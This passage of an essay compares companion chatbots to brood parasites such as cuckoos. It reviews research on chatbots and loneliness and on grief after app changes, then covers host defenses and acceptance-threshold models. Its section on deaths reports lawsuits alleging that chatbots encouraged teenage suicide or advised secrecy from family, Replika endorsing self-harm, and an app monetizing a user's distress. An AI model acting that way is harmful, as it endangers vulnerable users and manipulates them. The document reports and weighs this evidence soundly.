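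*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) had 183 people either chat with the companion app Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. Overall, Replika had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. People who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported a greater impact on their relationships, but that measure counted helpful and harmful effects alike.

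De Freitas reports that the word games were more habit-forming than Replika at a follow-up four weeks later. This is evidence against the idea that companion apps become a habit for most people who try them. It is weaker evidence about people who choose an app because they want a relationship with it.

A six-week trial that De Freitas co-authored had a more favorable result. Students who used a wellness-oriented AI companion had better wellbeing, were less lonely and felt more connected to their university than students who did not get the app. Since the other students were given no other activity, some of the benefit may have come from a daily routine or from expecting the app to help.

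*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), by Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI, is the largest of these chatbot trials. It randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for 28 days by typing or with one of two voice versions, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. On average, participants became slightly less lonely but also socialized slightly less. The trial had no group without AI, and Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

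They also reported small differences between the groups, such as less loneliness with voice than with text. But they adjusted these results for how long people used ChatGPT, which differed between the groups, and such an adjustment can create misleading differences. Another version of the paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

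For people who use a chatbot for a few minutes a day, these trials show neither a large lasting benefit nor a large harm. Kirk and colleagues likewise found that a month with a warm AI did no more for wellbeing than a month with a cold one.

### Whether AI takes the place of other people

One possible cost of using an AI is the loss of time that a person would otherwise have spent with friends or family.

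In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and blocked their access to more than thirty assistants. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group. The 14-day group also met more people in person and spent no less time working. Two weeks after the trial, its members were still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations, although only 442 people answered the follow-up survey.

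These effects are small, and participants knew whether they had given up AI for a long period, which may have influenced their answers. Their emotional state and general wellbeing did not clearly improve. Still, the trial provides the best evidence so far that using AI can reduce contact with other people. Some participants said they asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would normally have put to a chatbot.

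But this result does not fit the comparison with cuckoos very well, because about 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only about 3% of the conversations collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. If an AI that helps with work can replace human contact, it doesn't need to imitate a friend to do so. A companion app might replace more contact because it competes with friends directly, or less if people mostly use it when they would otherwise be alone.

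*Living with AI Companions* found that, among the 439 Character.AI users who answered both of its surveys, those who used chatbots more intensively tended to spend less time with others in person, and those with less human contact tended to have lower wellbeing. The links were weak. Each standard deviation increase in intensity was associated with 0.17 standard deviations less contact and, through that lower contact, about 0.02 standard deviations lower wellbeing. The researchers measured all three in the same follow-up survey, so the results cannot show which came first. Some people may have lost touch with friends before turning to a chatbot.

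Folk and Dunn (2026) could better test which came first because they surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries four times over a year. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, they found that people who increased their social use of chatbots later felt more emotionally isolated, as measured by a single question. Greater isolation also predicted more chatbot use. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not predict feeling less connected.

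The study therefore gives stronger evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots than that chatbots make people lonely. Folk told 404 Media that the effects were small and that other changes in people's lives could explain them. He thinks the results suggest a feedback loop but cautions against calling it a spiral.

### Heavy and isolated users

Small average effects could hide larger ones among people who use AI heavily or have few friends. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, people who spent longer with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less social, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' starting levels on these measures. But the researchers did not assign how long each person used it. A breakup during the trial, for example, could have made someone both lonelier and more inclined to talk to a chatbot.

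"Heavy" use is also relative here, since participants averaged just over 5 minutes a day and the heaviest user averaged 28. The results therefore cannot show what happens to someone who talks to a companion for hours.

In an earlier survey of 1,131 Character.AI users, intensive use was associated with lower wellbeing among people with small offline social networks, especially those who mainly wanted companionship, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026). People who used the app intensively and felt proud of it or found it meaningful tended to report higher wellbeing.

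If the app causes these differences, the people with the fewest alternatives lose the most. That would be the opposite of what happens with crows, which benefit most from a cuckoo when their nest is in greatest danger. But the differences may instead arise because people who are already unhappy and isolated use the app more. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn says nobody yet knows whether chatbots help severely lonely people.

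### Grief when a company changes a companion

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, partly because children could see sexual content. Replika responded by removing erotic roleplay for users everywhere, and characters that had flirted with users now told them "let's change the subject".

*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 12,793 Reddit posts from before and after the change. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, while positive ones rose from 24 to 60. The share of negative posts did not rise in the same weeks of 2022 or after another Replika update in June 2023, so the change probably caused the reaction. In late March, the company let users who had joined before February restore the old version.

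In *Mourning the Loss of AI Companions* (2026), the researchers later compared this event with OpenAI's move from GPT-4 to GPT-5. De Freitas reports that Replika users expressed more sadness than ChatGPT users, wrote more often in ways that suggested poor mental health, and more often described their companion as completely lost. But some ChatGPT users also grieved, including one quoted in *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) who wrote, "I am grieving because they are nothing like themselves on GPT-5".

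People who post on these forums are probably more attached than most users. The researchers also surveyed 120 Replika users. Of the losses the survey asked about, users expected to mourn only a pet more than their Replika. To check whether this was more than annoyance at losing a product, the researchers also asked about disappointment. Users expected losing a favorite app or car to disappoint them about as much as losing their Replika, but they expected to mourn the Replika more.

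Grief alone does not show that a relationship was harmful. People also grieve for pets, and few would call a dog a parasite for that reason. Unlike a pet, though, a companion is something a company can change or remove for reasons unrelated to the user. Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* reports that when the Soulmate app closed in 2023, users told the researcher Jaime Banks that they knew their companions weren't real but that their feelings were. Users who had a few days' notice could at least say goodbye. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, write that no platform has deliberately designed an ending for these relationships.

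### Deaths and suicide prevention

The most serious claims of harm concern suicide. In 2024, the mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, sued Character.AI. Her complaint, as summarized by Singh and colleagues, alleges that he became romantically attached to a chatbot and that it encouraged him to kill himself. In 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his use of ChatGPT. He had become isolated and dependent on it, and according to his chat transcripts, it had advised him not to tell his family about his plans.

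In May 2025, a federal judge allowed most of the claims in the Setzer case to proceed. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle that case and several others. Neither the ruling nor the settlement established that the chatbot caused Setzer's death, because the judge decided only whether the claims could proceed and a settlement ends a case without a verdict. OpenAI has denied that ChatGPT caused Raine's death.

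Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 30 of them (3%) said, without being asked, that the app had stopped their suicidal thoughts. According to De Freitas, 90% of the students surveyed were lonely, compared with 53% in similar student populations.

These accounts deserve weight, but the survey had no comparison group to show how many students would have recovered without Replika. It could not include anyone who had died and probably missed people who had quit because the app made them feel worse. Lawsuits have the opposite bias because they arise from the worst outcomes. Neither source can show whether companion apps prevent more deaths than they contribute to.

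The same app can also support one user and endanger another. Scientific American describes a study of nearly 600 Reddit posts about Replika and mental health, written between 2017 and 2021. Many users praised Replika's support, but in at least two cases it endorsed self-harm or suicide when a user asked. Those conversations predate companion apps built on today's language models, so they do not show how often current apps would respond this way.

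### Which companion apps meet the criteria

The table applies the four criteria to the two cuckoos and to companion apps.

| Criterion | Common cuckoo | Great spotted cuckoo with crows | Companion app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close, lasting relationship | Yes | Yes | For some regular users |
| The other party gains | Yes | Yes | Often, but some companies lose money |
| Host or user is worse off overall | Yes | When predators are rare | Not shown on average, possible for some |
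| The gain comes from the loss | Yes | When predators are rare | Depends on how the app earns money |

On this evidence, companion apps as a group do not qualify as parasites, because nobody has shown that they leave the average user worse off. An individual user's relationship with an app could still be parasitic. The clearest candidate is Chen and Hiniker's participant who paid for more messages to win back an AI boyfriend that had blocked her, since the company earned money directly from her distress. But whether the app left her worse off overall also depends on any comfort it had given her before.

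A company's losses do not rule out parasitism. Character.AI lost money on its users, but people can lose time or human contact to a product that fails as a business. Such a product would be harmful without meeting the second criterion, much as a host bird has still lost its brood if the cuckoo chick later dies in the nest.

To measure the net effect directly, researchers could repeat the experiment by Zhao and colleagues with people who have used a companion app for months. They would have to follow participants long enough to separate the effects of the app from the distress of giving it up. That distress could make people feel worse in the first weeks even if they would eventually be better off without the app. Researchers who ran only a short trial would then mistake it for evidence that the app had been helping.

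## Which defenses hosts evolve and why they rarely reject chicks

A host can act against a parasite when the adult parasite approaches the nest, after it lays its egg, or after the chick hatches, and the host saves more by acting early. A pair that drives off a cuckoo keeps all its eggs, while one that later removes the cuckoo's egg has usually lost only the one egg that the cuckoo took. By the time most hosts could reject a common cuckoo chick, their own brood is dead, and rejecting the chick would save them only the remaining weeks of feeding.

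### Mobbing the adult

Hosts seem to learn what an adult parasite looks like. Feeney and colleagues report that hosts recognize parasites by features such as a ring around the eye or barred underparts, and that they often learn by watching other birds mob one. Yellow warblers in North America have a separate alarm call for cowbirds. Parasites succeed less often against large colonies and groups that breed cooperatively. Some hosts sit on the nest so that the parasite cannot reach it.

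The common cuckoo's resemblance to a hawk protects it only until nearby hosts learn to tell the two apart. Cuckoos also vary in color, and hosts mob the rarer form less, presumably because fewer of them have learned to recognize it. Some parasites instead endure the hosts' attacks. In one study, mockingbirds attacked shiny cowbirds on about 80% of laying visits, but the cowbirds stayed until they had laid. The attacks did reduce the number of eggs the cowbirds destroyed.

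Mobbing can also reveal the nest's location. Rare Bird Alert's *When Defence Betrays* describes a cuckoo that used a male gray bushchat's alarm calls and lunges to gradually locate his nest, then laid its egg while he was still attacking.

### Rejecting the egg

A host that detects a foreign egg may lift it out, sometimes after puncturing it, or it may bury the egg in the nest lining or desert the nest. It can detect a foreign egg by comparing each egg with a memory of its own, or by picking out whichever egg looks different from the rest. Picking the odd one out fails if parasites' eggs outnumber the host's, and memory doesn't help against a near-perfect copy. Great reed warblers use both methods, as do tawny-flanked prinias, which are small African warblers.

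The memory may come from experience. Moskát, Bán and Hauber (2014), in *Naïve hosts of avian brood parasites accept foreign eggs*, put a foreign egg into the empty nests of great reed warblers in Hungary. When the clutch reached five, they replaced one of the host's eggs with another foreign egg. Seven of the eight first-time breeders accepted the foreign egg both times. The 11 older females ejected foreign eggs more often, especially in the second test, when four that had accepted the first egg threw out the second. But older birds have also had more chances to see cuckoos, and another team found no effect of age in the same species farther north.

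Parasites counter egg rejection mainly with mimicry. According to *Host learning selects for the coevolution of greater egg mimicry*, hosts of the best-matching common cuckoo strains reject 60% to 100% of foreign eggs, while hosts of poorer mimics reject 0% to 40%. Several Australasian bronze-cuckoos instead lay dark eggs that hosts apparently cannot see inside their dark, domed nests. Other parasites lay thick-shelled eggs that are hard to puncture, and some destroy the nests of hosts that reject their eggs.

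Egg rejection can also conflict with an older response. Many ground-nesting birds roll a stray egg back into the nest, as the herring gulls did in Baerends and Drent's experiments. Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Dynamics of evolutionary succession and coordination between opposite adaptations in cuckoo hosts*, put a blue clay egg just outside the nest cup of Oriental magpie-robins, which are common cuckoo hosts. None of the 24 pairs retrieved it and half rejected it, although 13 of 24 other pairs retrieved one of their own eggs from the same spot. White-rumped shamas, close relatives with no known cuckoo parasitism in the area, rejected the clay egg at only 3 of 23 nests. The comparison suggests that parasitism can turn an automatic caring response into a selective one. But it involves only two species, and the shamas also rarely retrieved the clay egg, with most ignoring it.

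### Laying more distinctive eggs

Hosts can also evolve eggs that make foreign ones easier to spot. If each female's eggs look alike but differ from her neighbors' eggs, a parasite's egg will match few clutches.

Spottiswoode and Stevens (2011), in *How to evade a coevolving brood parasite*, studied this defense in three Zambian warblers and their parasite, the cuckoo finch. They measured ten traits of each egg, covering color, brightness and pattern as a bird would see them, and calculated the difference between any two eggs *a* and *b* as a distance:

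*d*(*a*, *b*) = √[(*a*₁ − *b*₁)² + (*a*₂ − *b*₂)² + … + (*a*₁₀ − *b*₁₀)²]

The average distance between eggs, a measure of how much a species' eggs vary, was 0.65 for the tawny-flanked prinia, 0.46 for the rattling cisticola and 0.38 for the red-faced cisticola. The researchers placed eggs from other nests of the same species in each host's clutch to test how different an egg had to be for the birds to notice. Prinias, which have the most variable eggs, were the least discriminating. Red-faced cisticolas were the most discriminating, and rattling cisticolas were in between on both measures.

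In a simulation based on these results, the two strategies protected hosts about equally well. Cuckoo finches have evolved variable eggs in response, particularly the strain that parasitizes prinias. But a female does not choose nests where the eggs match her own, so hosts still reject many of the parasitic eggs. The result fits the idea that a good defense of one kind reduces the need for another, but three species are too few to establish a general trade-off.

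### Rejecting or underfeeding the chick

Biologists know of fewer defenses against chicks. Some hosts desert the chick, peck it, or bring it less food or poorer food. Reed warblers desert some cuckoo chicks that stay in the nest unusually long, so Davies's statement that hosts never reject the common cuckoo chick no longer holds. *Equal rights for chick brood parasites* (Grim 2007) attributes the desertion to a built-in time limit on parental care. The parents do not have to recognize the chick as foreign, and in experiments they sometimes deserted their own young too.

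*A recognition-free mechanism for reliable rejection of brood parasites* (2007) argues that a time limit on parental care works because a cuckoo needs longer in the nest than the host's own brood. Better mimicry would not defeat this limit, just as a fixed daily limit on a companion app does not depend on the user seeing through the character's appeals.

When hosts do judge a chick by its appearance or voice, parasites can evolve chicks that match the hosts' own. The University of Cambridge reports that bronze-cuckoo lineages with different hosts have strikingly different chicks and may be starting to split into separate species. Hosts might in turn benefit from chicks that vary in appearance, as prinias benefit from variable eggs. Attisano (2026) lists a series of studies on variable nestlings in a cuckoo and its host in New Caledonia.

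Hosts can still discriminate against parasitic young that have left the nest. Screaming cowbird fledglings, which resemble young baywings, survive better in baywings' care than the less similar fledglings of shiny cowbirds.

### Tolerating the parasite

Tolerance means enduring parasitism while limiting the damage. Great spotted cuckoos often break magpie eggs when they lay, but their chicks grow up alongside the young magpies, so magpies that lay larger clutches have more surviving young in parasitized nests. In nests with cowbirds, the host's chicks tend to grow faster and leave sooner, which may be another form of tolerance. Because tolerance does not stop the parasite from breeding, it puts little pressure on the parasite to evolve countermeasures.

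A host of the common cuckoo cannot save part of a parasitized brood. Some biologists have suggested that such hosts could lay smaller clutches and breed more often, so that they lose fewer eggs to each cuckoo. *The Evolution of Clutch Size in Hosts of Avian Brood Parasites* (Medina, Langmore and colleagues, 2017) shows that this can fail because more nests also give cuckoos more opportunities. Without parasites, a bird that raises four broods of five and a bird that raises five broods of four each produce 20 young. If each loses one brood, the first raises 15 young and the second raises 16. But if cuckoos take a quarter of all broods, both raise 15 on average.

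The researchers' full model predicts that hosts should keep the same clutch size or lay more eggs. In their comparison of 828 bird species, hosts did not have smaller clutches than other birds, and hosts that were harmed more by a parasite had larger clutches. Small clutches therefore do not seem to be a general way of coping with cuckoos.

### Why learning to recognize chicks could backfire

A reed warbler may throw out an egg that differs slightly from its own, yet feed a chick that grows to several times the warbler's weight. In 1993, the biologist Arnon Lotem offered an influential explanation for this, based on how birds might learn to recognize their young.

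A bird that learns what its eggs look like from its first clutch sees its own eggs even if the clutch includes a cuckoo egg. At worst, it learns to accept both kinds and does no worse than a bird that accepts every egg. Learning to recognize chicks from a first brood is riskier because a common cuckoo chick is soon alone in the nest. A parent that learns from this chick will mistake cuckoos for its own young and reject its real chicks for the rest of its life.

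A simplified calculation shows why the risk outweighs the benefit. Let *p* be the chance that a cuckoo takes over a brood, *w* the number of young in a brood without a cuckoo, and *r* the chance that a parent that rejects a cuckoo chick has time to breed again that season. Compared with accepting every chick, learning has these average effects on each later breeding attempt:

gain from correct learning = (1 − *p*) × *p* × *r* × *w*(1 − *p*)

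loss from mistaken learning = *p* × *w*(1 − *p*)

The gain requires that the first brood was the bird's own, that the current one is a cuckoo and that there is time for a replacement brood, which may also be parasitized. The loss requires only that the first brood was a cuckoo. With *p* = 0.2, *r* = 0.5 and *w* = 3, the gain is 0.19 young per attempt and the loss is 0.48. Dividing the gain by the loss gives *r*(1 − *p*), which is below 1 whenever there is any parasitism. Under these assumptions, learning to recognize chicks from the first brood never gives the host a net benefit, however common cuckoos are.

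The argument is weaker when parasites grow up beside the host's young, because the parent then sees both. Lotem noted that most known cases of chick rejection involved parasites of this kind.

### Grim's objections

Tomáš Grim, a Czech ornithologist, disputes the assumption that hosts learn to recognize their young in this way. In *Ejecting chick cheats* (Grim, 2011), he points out that first-year birds of many host species already reject foreign eggs, and that most studies find no effect of a female's age. A first brood could not mislead a bird whose recognition is innate. He also doubts that the model applies to species that reject nearly every foreign egg, since birds that had learned from a parasitized clutch should accept them. The Hungarian great reed warblers fit Lotem's assumption better, but only eight of them were known to be first-time breeders.

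A host can also reject a chick without knowing what its own young look like, as reed warblers do. Feeney and colleagues take such cases as indirect support for Lotem's model because these hosts avoid the risk of learning from the wrong chick. But the cases also show that hosts can evolve chick rejection despite that risk. Lotem's model can explain why rejection that depends on learning to recognize one's own chicks is unlikely to evolve, but not why hosts so seldom reject chicks in other ways.

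Chick rejection may also seem rarer than it is. Grim reviewed research on the common cuckoo from 1985 to 2005 and found that biologists had tested 54 host species with foreign eggs but only five with foreign chicks. Only two of 16 studies of cuckoo chicks were designed to test whether hosts discriminate against them. Many studies also end before the chicks fledge, and researchers can notice a missing egg more easily than a chick that gets slightly less food. But the shortage of tests does not fully explain why hosts seem to reject chicks so rarely, since reed warblers are among the best-studied hosts and still raise cuckoos.

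### How an early defense can prevent a later one

Grim (2006), in *The evolution of nestling discrimination by hosts of parasitic birds*, argues that hosts rarely reject cuckoo chicks because parasites are too rare to select strongly for it, and hosts make the chicks rarer still by rejecting eggs. He calls this the rarer enemy effect. He also notes that almost all birds have abilities they could use to detect a foreign chick, so a lack of ability is unlikely to be the reason.

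If cuckoos laid in 20% of nests and hosts rejected 90% of the cuckoo eggs, only 2% of nests would contain a cuckoo chick. A new tendency to reject chicks would then help one-tenth as often as in a species that accepted every egg, but it could still cause parents to reject their own chicks in the other nests.

Strategy blocking is a more general version of this idea, in which an effective defense at one stage weakens selection for defenses at another, especially if the additional defense has substantial drawbacks. A late defense could also block an earlier one, so a host that reliably rejects chicks may gain little from rejecting eggs. One defense can also help another evolve. Recognizing adult cuckoos, for example, might make it easier for a species to evolve recognition of their eggs or chicks. Feeney and colleagues caution that both effects are hard to demonstrate.

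The great reed warblers studied by Moskát and colleagues are a difficult case for the rarer enemy effect. Cuckoos laid in about 64% of nests in the area, and this species rejects only about a third of natural cuckoo eggs. By that estimate, roughly 43% of nests would keep a cuckoo egg, so cuckoo chicks should not be rare there. Either some other constraint prevents chick rejection, or parasitism has not been this heavy for long enough for it to evolve.

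### Hosts that do reject cuckoo chicks

The best-known hosts that reject chicks live in Australia. *Escalation of a coevolutionary arms race through host rejection* (Langmore, Hunt and Kilner, 2003) reports that superb fairy-wrens deserted 40% of nests with a lone Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo chick and every nest with a lone shining bronze-cuckoo chick. The fairy-wrens in that study never deserted a brood of their own.

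One cue for rejecting a chick is that it is alone in the nest, since a bronze-cuckoo evicts all the others. This cue can mislead a pair that has hatched only one chick of its own. In *Flexible cuckoo chick-rejection rules in the superb fairy-wren* (Langmore, Cockburn and colleagues, 2009), females sometimes abandoned a single fairy-wren chick. Experienced females were more likely than first-time breeders to desert a lone cuckoo and to keep a lone chick of their own. Experience made the birds more accurate, which is the opposite of what Lotem feared.

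Fairy-wrens also respond to the chick's begging calls, which may explain why they treat the two cuckoos differently. Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo chicks sound like young fairy-wrens, whereas the shining bronze-cuckoo uses fairy-wrens as hosts only occasionally. *The coevolutionary arms race between Horsfield's Bronze-Cuckoos and Superb Fairy-wrens* (2010) concludes that the mimicry evolved in response to chick rejection. Although the mimicry is far from perfect, it lets 60% of Horsfield's chicks escape rejection.

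By the time fairy-wrens desert a cuckoo chick, they have lost their own brood and can only start again. Gerygones, small warblers that host the little bronze-cuckoo, can remove the cuckoo within hours of its hatching, before it has evicted their young. Grim describes video recordings from two studies in which parents picked up a living cuckoo chick in their bills and threw it out of the nest.

Parents made no mistakes in one of the studies, though the sample was small, but in the other they often threw out their own chicks as well. Grim takes these errors as a sign that the birds were trying to tell the chicks apart, but he wants better evidence that the ejected chicks were healthy, because birds also remove sick chicks.

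Both fairy-wrens and gerygones usually accept cuckoo eggs, as Grim's theory predicts. Fairy-wrens almost always do, though *First recorded evidence of ejection of a cuckoo egg in a fairy-wren species* reports an exception. It is unclear why gerygones accept them. Sato, Mikami and Ueda (2010) report that large-billed gerygones do not reject even eggs that look quite different from their own. Grim, however, cites a colleague's unpublished observation that gerygones do eject such eggs. If so, the dark color of real cuckoo eggs may protect them.

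Sato and colleagues suggest that keeping the cuckoo egg may even help the host, because a second cuckoo that visits the nest will remove an egg before laying. If the nest contains only two gerygone eggs, the host is certain to lose one. If it also contains a cuckoo egg and the visitor chooses at random, the chance of losing a gerygone egg falls to two in three. The host benefits only if it can get rid of the cuckoo chick later.

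| Host | Response to cuckoo eggs | Response to cuckoo chicks |
|---|---|---|
| Reed warbler | Rejects them in some populations | Deserts some that stay too long |
| Dunnock | Accepts them | Accepts them |
| Superb fairy-wren | Almost always accepts them | Deserts many |
| Large-billed gerygone | Accepts them | Throws some out |

Dunnocks accept both cuckoo eggs and chicks, but this does not contradict Grim's prediction, which concerns hosts that cannot keep out cuckoo eggs because they are too hard to detect. The cuckoo eggs in dunnock nests are an obvious mismatch, so dunnocks may not have evolved a defense at either stage yet.

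## What defenses cost and when acceptance pays

A dunnock that accepts every egg will raise any cuckoo that hatches in its nest, but it will never throw out its own eggs by mistake. A host that rejects odd-looking eggs risks making that mistake in every nest, including the many that no cuckoo has visited. Whether rejection is worthwhile depends on how often cuckoos lay, how often the host makes mistakes and how much it loses by accepting a cuckoo egg.

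### The reed warbler calculation

In 1996, Davies, Brooke and Kacelnik calculated how many of its own eggs a pair of reed warblers would have left under each policy when cuckoos lay eggs that mimic the warblers'.

| | Cuckoo egg in the nest | No cuckoo egg |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every egg | 0 | 4 |
| Reject odd eggs | 1.75 | 3.6 |

An average clutch has four eggs, so a pair that accepts every egg keeps all four if no cuckoo comes. If a cuckoo does come, she takes one egg and her chick ejects the other three.

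A pair of warblers that rejects eggs can save part of a parasitized clutch. In 30% of rejections, however, the warblers remove the wrong egg, the cuckoo hatches and they again save none of their own eggs. In the other 70%, they remove the cuckoo egg but crack an average of 0.5 of their own, which leaves 2.5. On average, they save (0.7 × 2.5) + (0.3 × 0) = 1.75 eggs.

For nests without a cuckoo egg, the researchers assumed that rejecting pairs make mistakes equally often. Each mistake costs 1.2 eggs on average, so the payoff is (0.7 × 4) + (0.3 × 2.8) = 3.64, which Davies rounds to 3.6. Rejection therefore costs about 0.4 eggs when there is no cuckoo egg and gains 1.75 when there is one. If *p* is the share of nests with a cuckoo egg, the two policies do equally well when

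0.4 × (1 − *p*) = 1.75 × *p*

which gives a threshold of

*p*\* = 0.4 / (0.4 + 1.75) ≈ 19%

Above 19%, rejection pays, and below it, acceptance does. (With the unrounded 3.64, the threshold is 17%.)

Cuckoos laid in 22% of warbler nests at Davies's study sites in the English fens in 1985, in 9% the next year and in about 6% across Britain. Most of these rates are below the threshold at which rejecting eggs becomes worthwhile, and the warblers accepted 97% of mimetic model eggs and 81% of real cuckoo eggs. When the researchers put a stuffed cuckoo on the nest, rejection of the model eggs rose to 56%. Every pair should have rejected them if a cuckoo at the nest always meant a cuckoo egg, but Davies points out that cuckoos also visit nests just to inspect them.

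### When accepting still leaves the host something

Unlike reed warblers, many hosts of cowbirds and great spotted cuckoos still raise some of their own young when they accept. To illustrate the difference this makes, suppose that a host with the reed warbler's other payoffs keeps a value of *r* eggs when it accepts. Rejection then gains only 1.75 − *r*, and the threshold becomes

*p*\* = 0.4 / (0.4 + 1.75 − *r*)

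| Value kept by accepting (*r*) | Share of nests parasitized before rejection pays |
|---|---|
| 0 | 19% |
| 0.5 | 24% |
| 1 | 35% |
| 1.5 | 62% |
| 1.75 or more | Rejection never pays |

A host with *r* = 1.5 loses 2.5 of its four eggs to each parasite but should still accept unless parasites use more than 62% of nests, because the defense recovers very little of the loss. A weak defense can therefore be the best policy when a parasite does little harm, and sometimes even when it does a lot.

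For a companion app, *r* would stand for the comfort or company that a user gets from it. Someone who gains nearly as much from the app as they would from giving it up has little reason to guard against it, especially if wariness also does harm, such as making them doubt a friend's sincere affection. Researchers have not measured these payoffs in people, so only the direction of the effect can be applied to them. The payoffs also depend on the real outcome, which a user who feels comforted may misjudge.

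### An acceptance threshold that moves with the risk

The reed warbler calculation compares only two policies, but a host can also be more or less strict. Hudson Kern Reeve proposed a general model in which an animal accepts anything that differs from its own kind by less than some threshold. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Cuckoo Hosts Fine‐Tune Their Egg Rejection After Experiencing a Parasitism Event* that a host with a lax threshold keeps more parasitic eggs, while a host with a strict one throws out more of its own. The best threshold becomes stricter as parasitism becomes more likely.

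In an invented example, a bird inspects the oddest egg in its nest and scores how odd it looks. When the egg is the bird's own, the scores follow a bell curve centered on 0. When it is a cuckoo's, they follow a bell curve centered on 2, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. Throwing out its own egg costs the bird one egg, and keeping a cuckoo egg costs it the three others. The best threshold *t* is the score at which the expected losses from keeping and rejecting the egg are equal:

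*t* = 1 + ½ ln[(1 − *p*) / 3*p*]

If cuckoos lay in 5% of nests, the threshold *t* is 1.92, and the bird rejects 53% of cuckoo eggs while throwing out one of its own in 3% of nests without a cuckoo egg. If they lay in 30% of nests, *t* falls to 0.87, and the bird rejects 87% of cuckoo eggs but throws out one of its own in 19% of nests without one. At this level of parasitism, the stricter threshold is worth the additional mistakes.

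Several hosts become stricter after finding a foreign egg. *Host learning selects for the coevolution of greater egg mimicry* reports an experiment on American robins, which usually reject cowbird eggs. The researchers gave each nest a model egg that resembled either a cowbird's or a robin's, removed it a day later if it was still there, and added a deep blue egg. Robins rejected the blue egg at 18 of 23 nests after the cowbird-like egg and at 9 of 20 after the robin-like one. In *Experimental shift in hosts' acceptance threshold of inaccurate-mimic brood parasite eggs*, Hauber, Moskát and Bán found that great reed warblers can change their threshold for accepting eggs within one laying period.

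Li and colleagues saw a larger change in gray bushchats, a common cuckoo host in southwestern China. Only 1 of 18 pairs rejected a blue model egg, but 6 of 11 did so after rejecting a white egg from another species. This experiment was less tightly controlled than the one on robins because the second egg arrived later in incubation, so the bushchats had more time to learn what their own eggs looked like.

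The sight of a cuckoo triggers egg rejection less reliably. In *Phenotypic plasticity in Reed Warbler defence against brood parasitism*, Lindholm (1999) put stuffed cuckoos on reed warbler nests at two British sites with little or no parasitism, and the birds rejected no more model eggs than before. At one site, Llangorse Lake in Wales, she also displayed a stuffed cuckoo in the reeds for hours each day and played cuckoo calls, but this did not increase rejection either.

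### Recognizing an egg and keeping it anyway

The warblers at Llangorse Lake could tell that the model eggs were foreign. Lindholm saw birds brace against the reeds and pound a solid model egg up to 100 times in half an hour, but birds that pecked an egg were no more likely to reject it than to keep it. At Wicken Fen, where cuckoos were common, birds that pecked an egg went on to reject it. When Lindholm painted one of the warblers' own eggs brown, which made it look foreign but left it easy to break, the Llangorse birds rejected it about as often as the Wicken birds did. She concludes that both populations recognize odd eggs but birds at greater risk put more effort into removing them.

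Other hosts also keep eggs they seem to recognize as foreign. According to *Relationships between egg-recognition and egg-ejection in a grasp-ejector species*, rufous-tailed scrub robins can easily lift out a foreign egg, yet in 55% of cases they pecked it and left it in the nest. Acceptance is therefore poor evidence that a parasite has fooled its host. Similarly, a person who keeps chatting after a manipulative message may have seen through it and decided leaving wasn't worth the trouble.

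One defense can also interfere with another. Green-backed tits cover their eggs with nest material until the clutch is complete, probably to hide them from predators. In *Divergent Egg‐Rejection Strategies Between Laying and Incubation Periods in the Green‐Backed Tit*, Ye and Yang (2026) added a foreign egg to each of 16 nests during laying. All 16 pairs kept it at first, but 15 rejected it after they uncovered the eggs and began to incubate.

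### How often hosts reject their own eggs

The weakest part of the reed warbler calculation is the assumption that birds make as many mistakes in nests without a cuckoo egg as in nests with one. Stokke, Røskaft and colleagues checked this assumption in *Disappearance of eggs from non-parasitized nests of brood parasite hosts* by monitoring nests daily in eight populations of seven European species. They counted the loss of a single egg from an unparasitized nest as a mistake by the host. This overstates the error rate, since eggs also disappear when predators take them or parents knock them out.

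Even so, eggs disappeared from only about 7% of reed warbler and great reed warbler nests and from less than 1% of nests in the other species. Stokke and colleagues then calculated how much parasitism would make rejection worth these losses:

*p*\* = *L* / [(*F* − 1)(1 − *c*)]

Here a rejecting pair loses *L* of its own eggs by mistake, *F* is the clutch size, and *c* is the share of the remaining host young that survive beside a parasite. For the common cuckoo, *c* is normally zero. A larger *c* raises the threshold, as a larger *r* does in the illustration above.

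In seven of the eight populations, cuckoos were already common enough for rejection to benefit the hosts. The exception was a population of Spanish reed warblers, where 2.0% of nests were parasitized, below the threshold of 2.9% to 23.3%. The range is wide because nobody knows how many of the birds are rejecters, and if only a few are, those few must account for all the mistakes.

These losses would considerably change the result for British reed warblers. If rejecting pairs lost one egg in 7% of unparasitized nests, their average loss would be 0.07 eggs instead of 0.4, and the threshold would drop from 19% to about 4%. If only a quarter of pairs were rejecters and they made all the mistakes, the threshold would be about 14%. Spanish losses may not apply in Britain, but they suggest that mistakes alone may not explain why British warblers accept so many cuckoo eggs.

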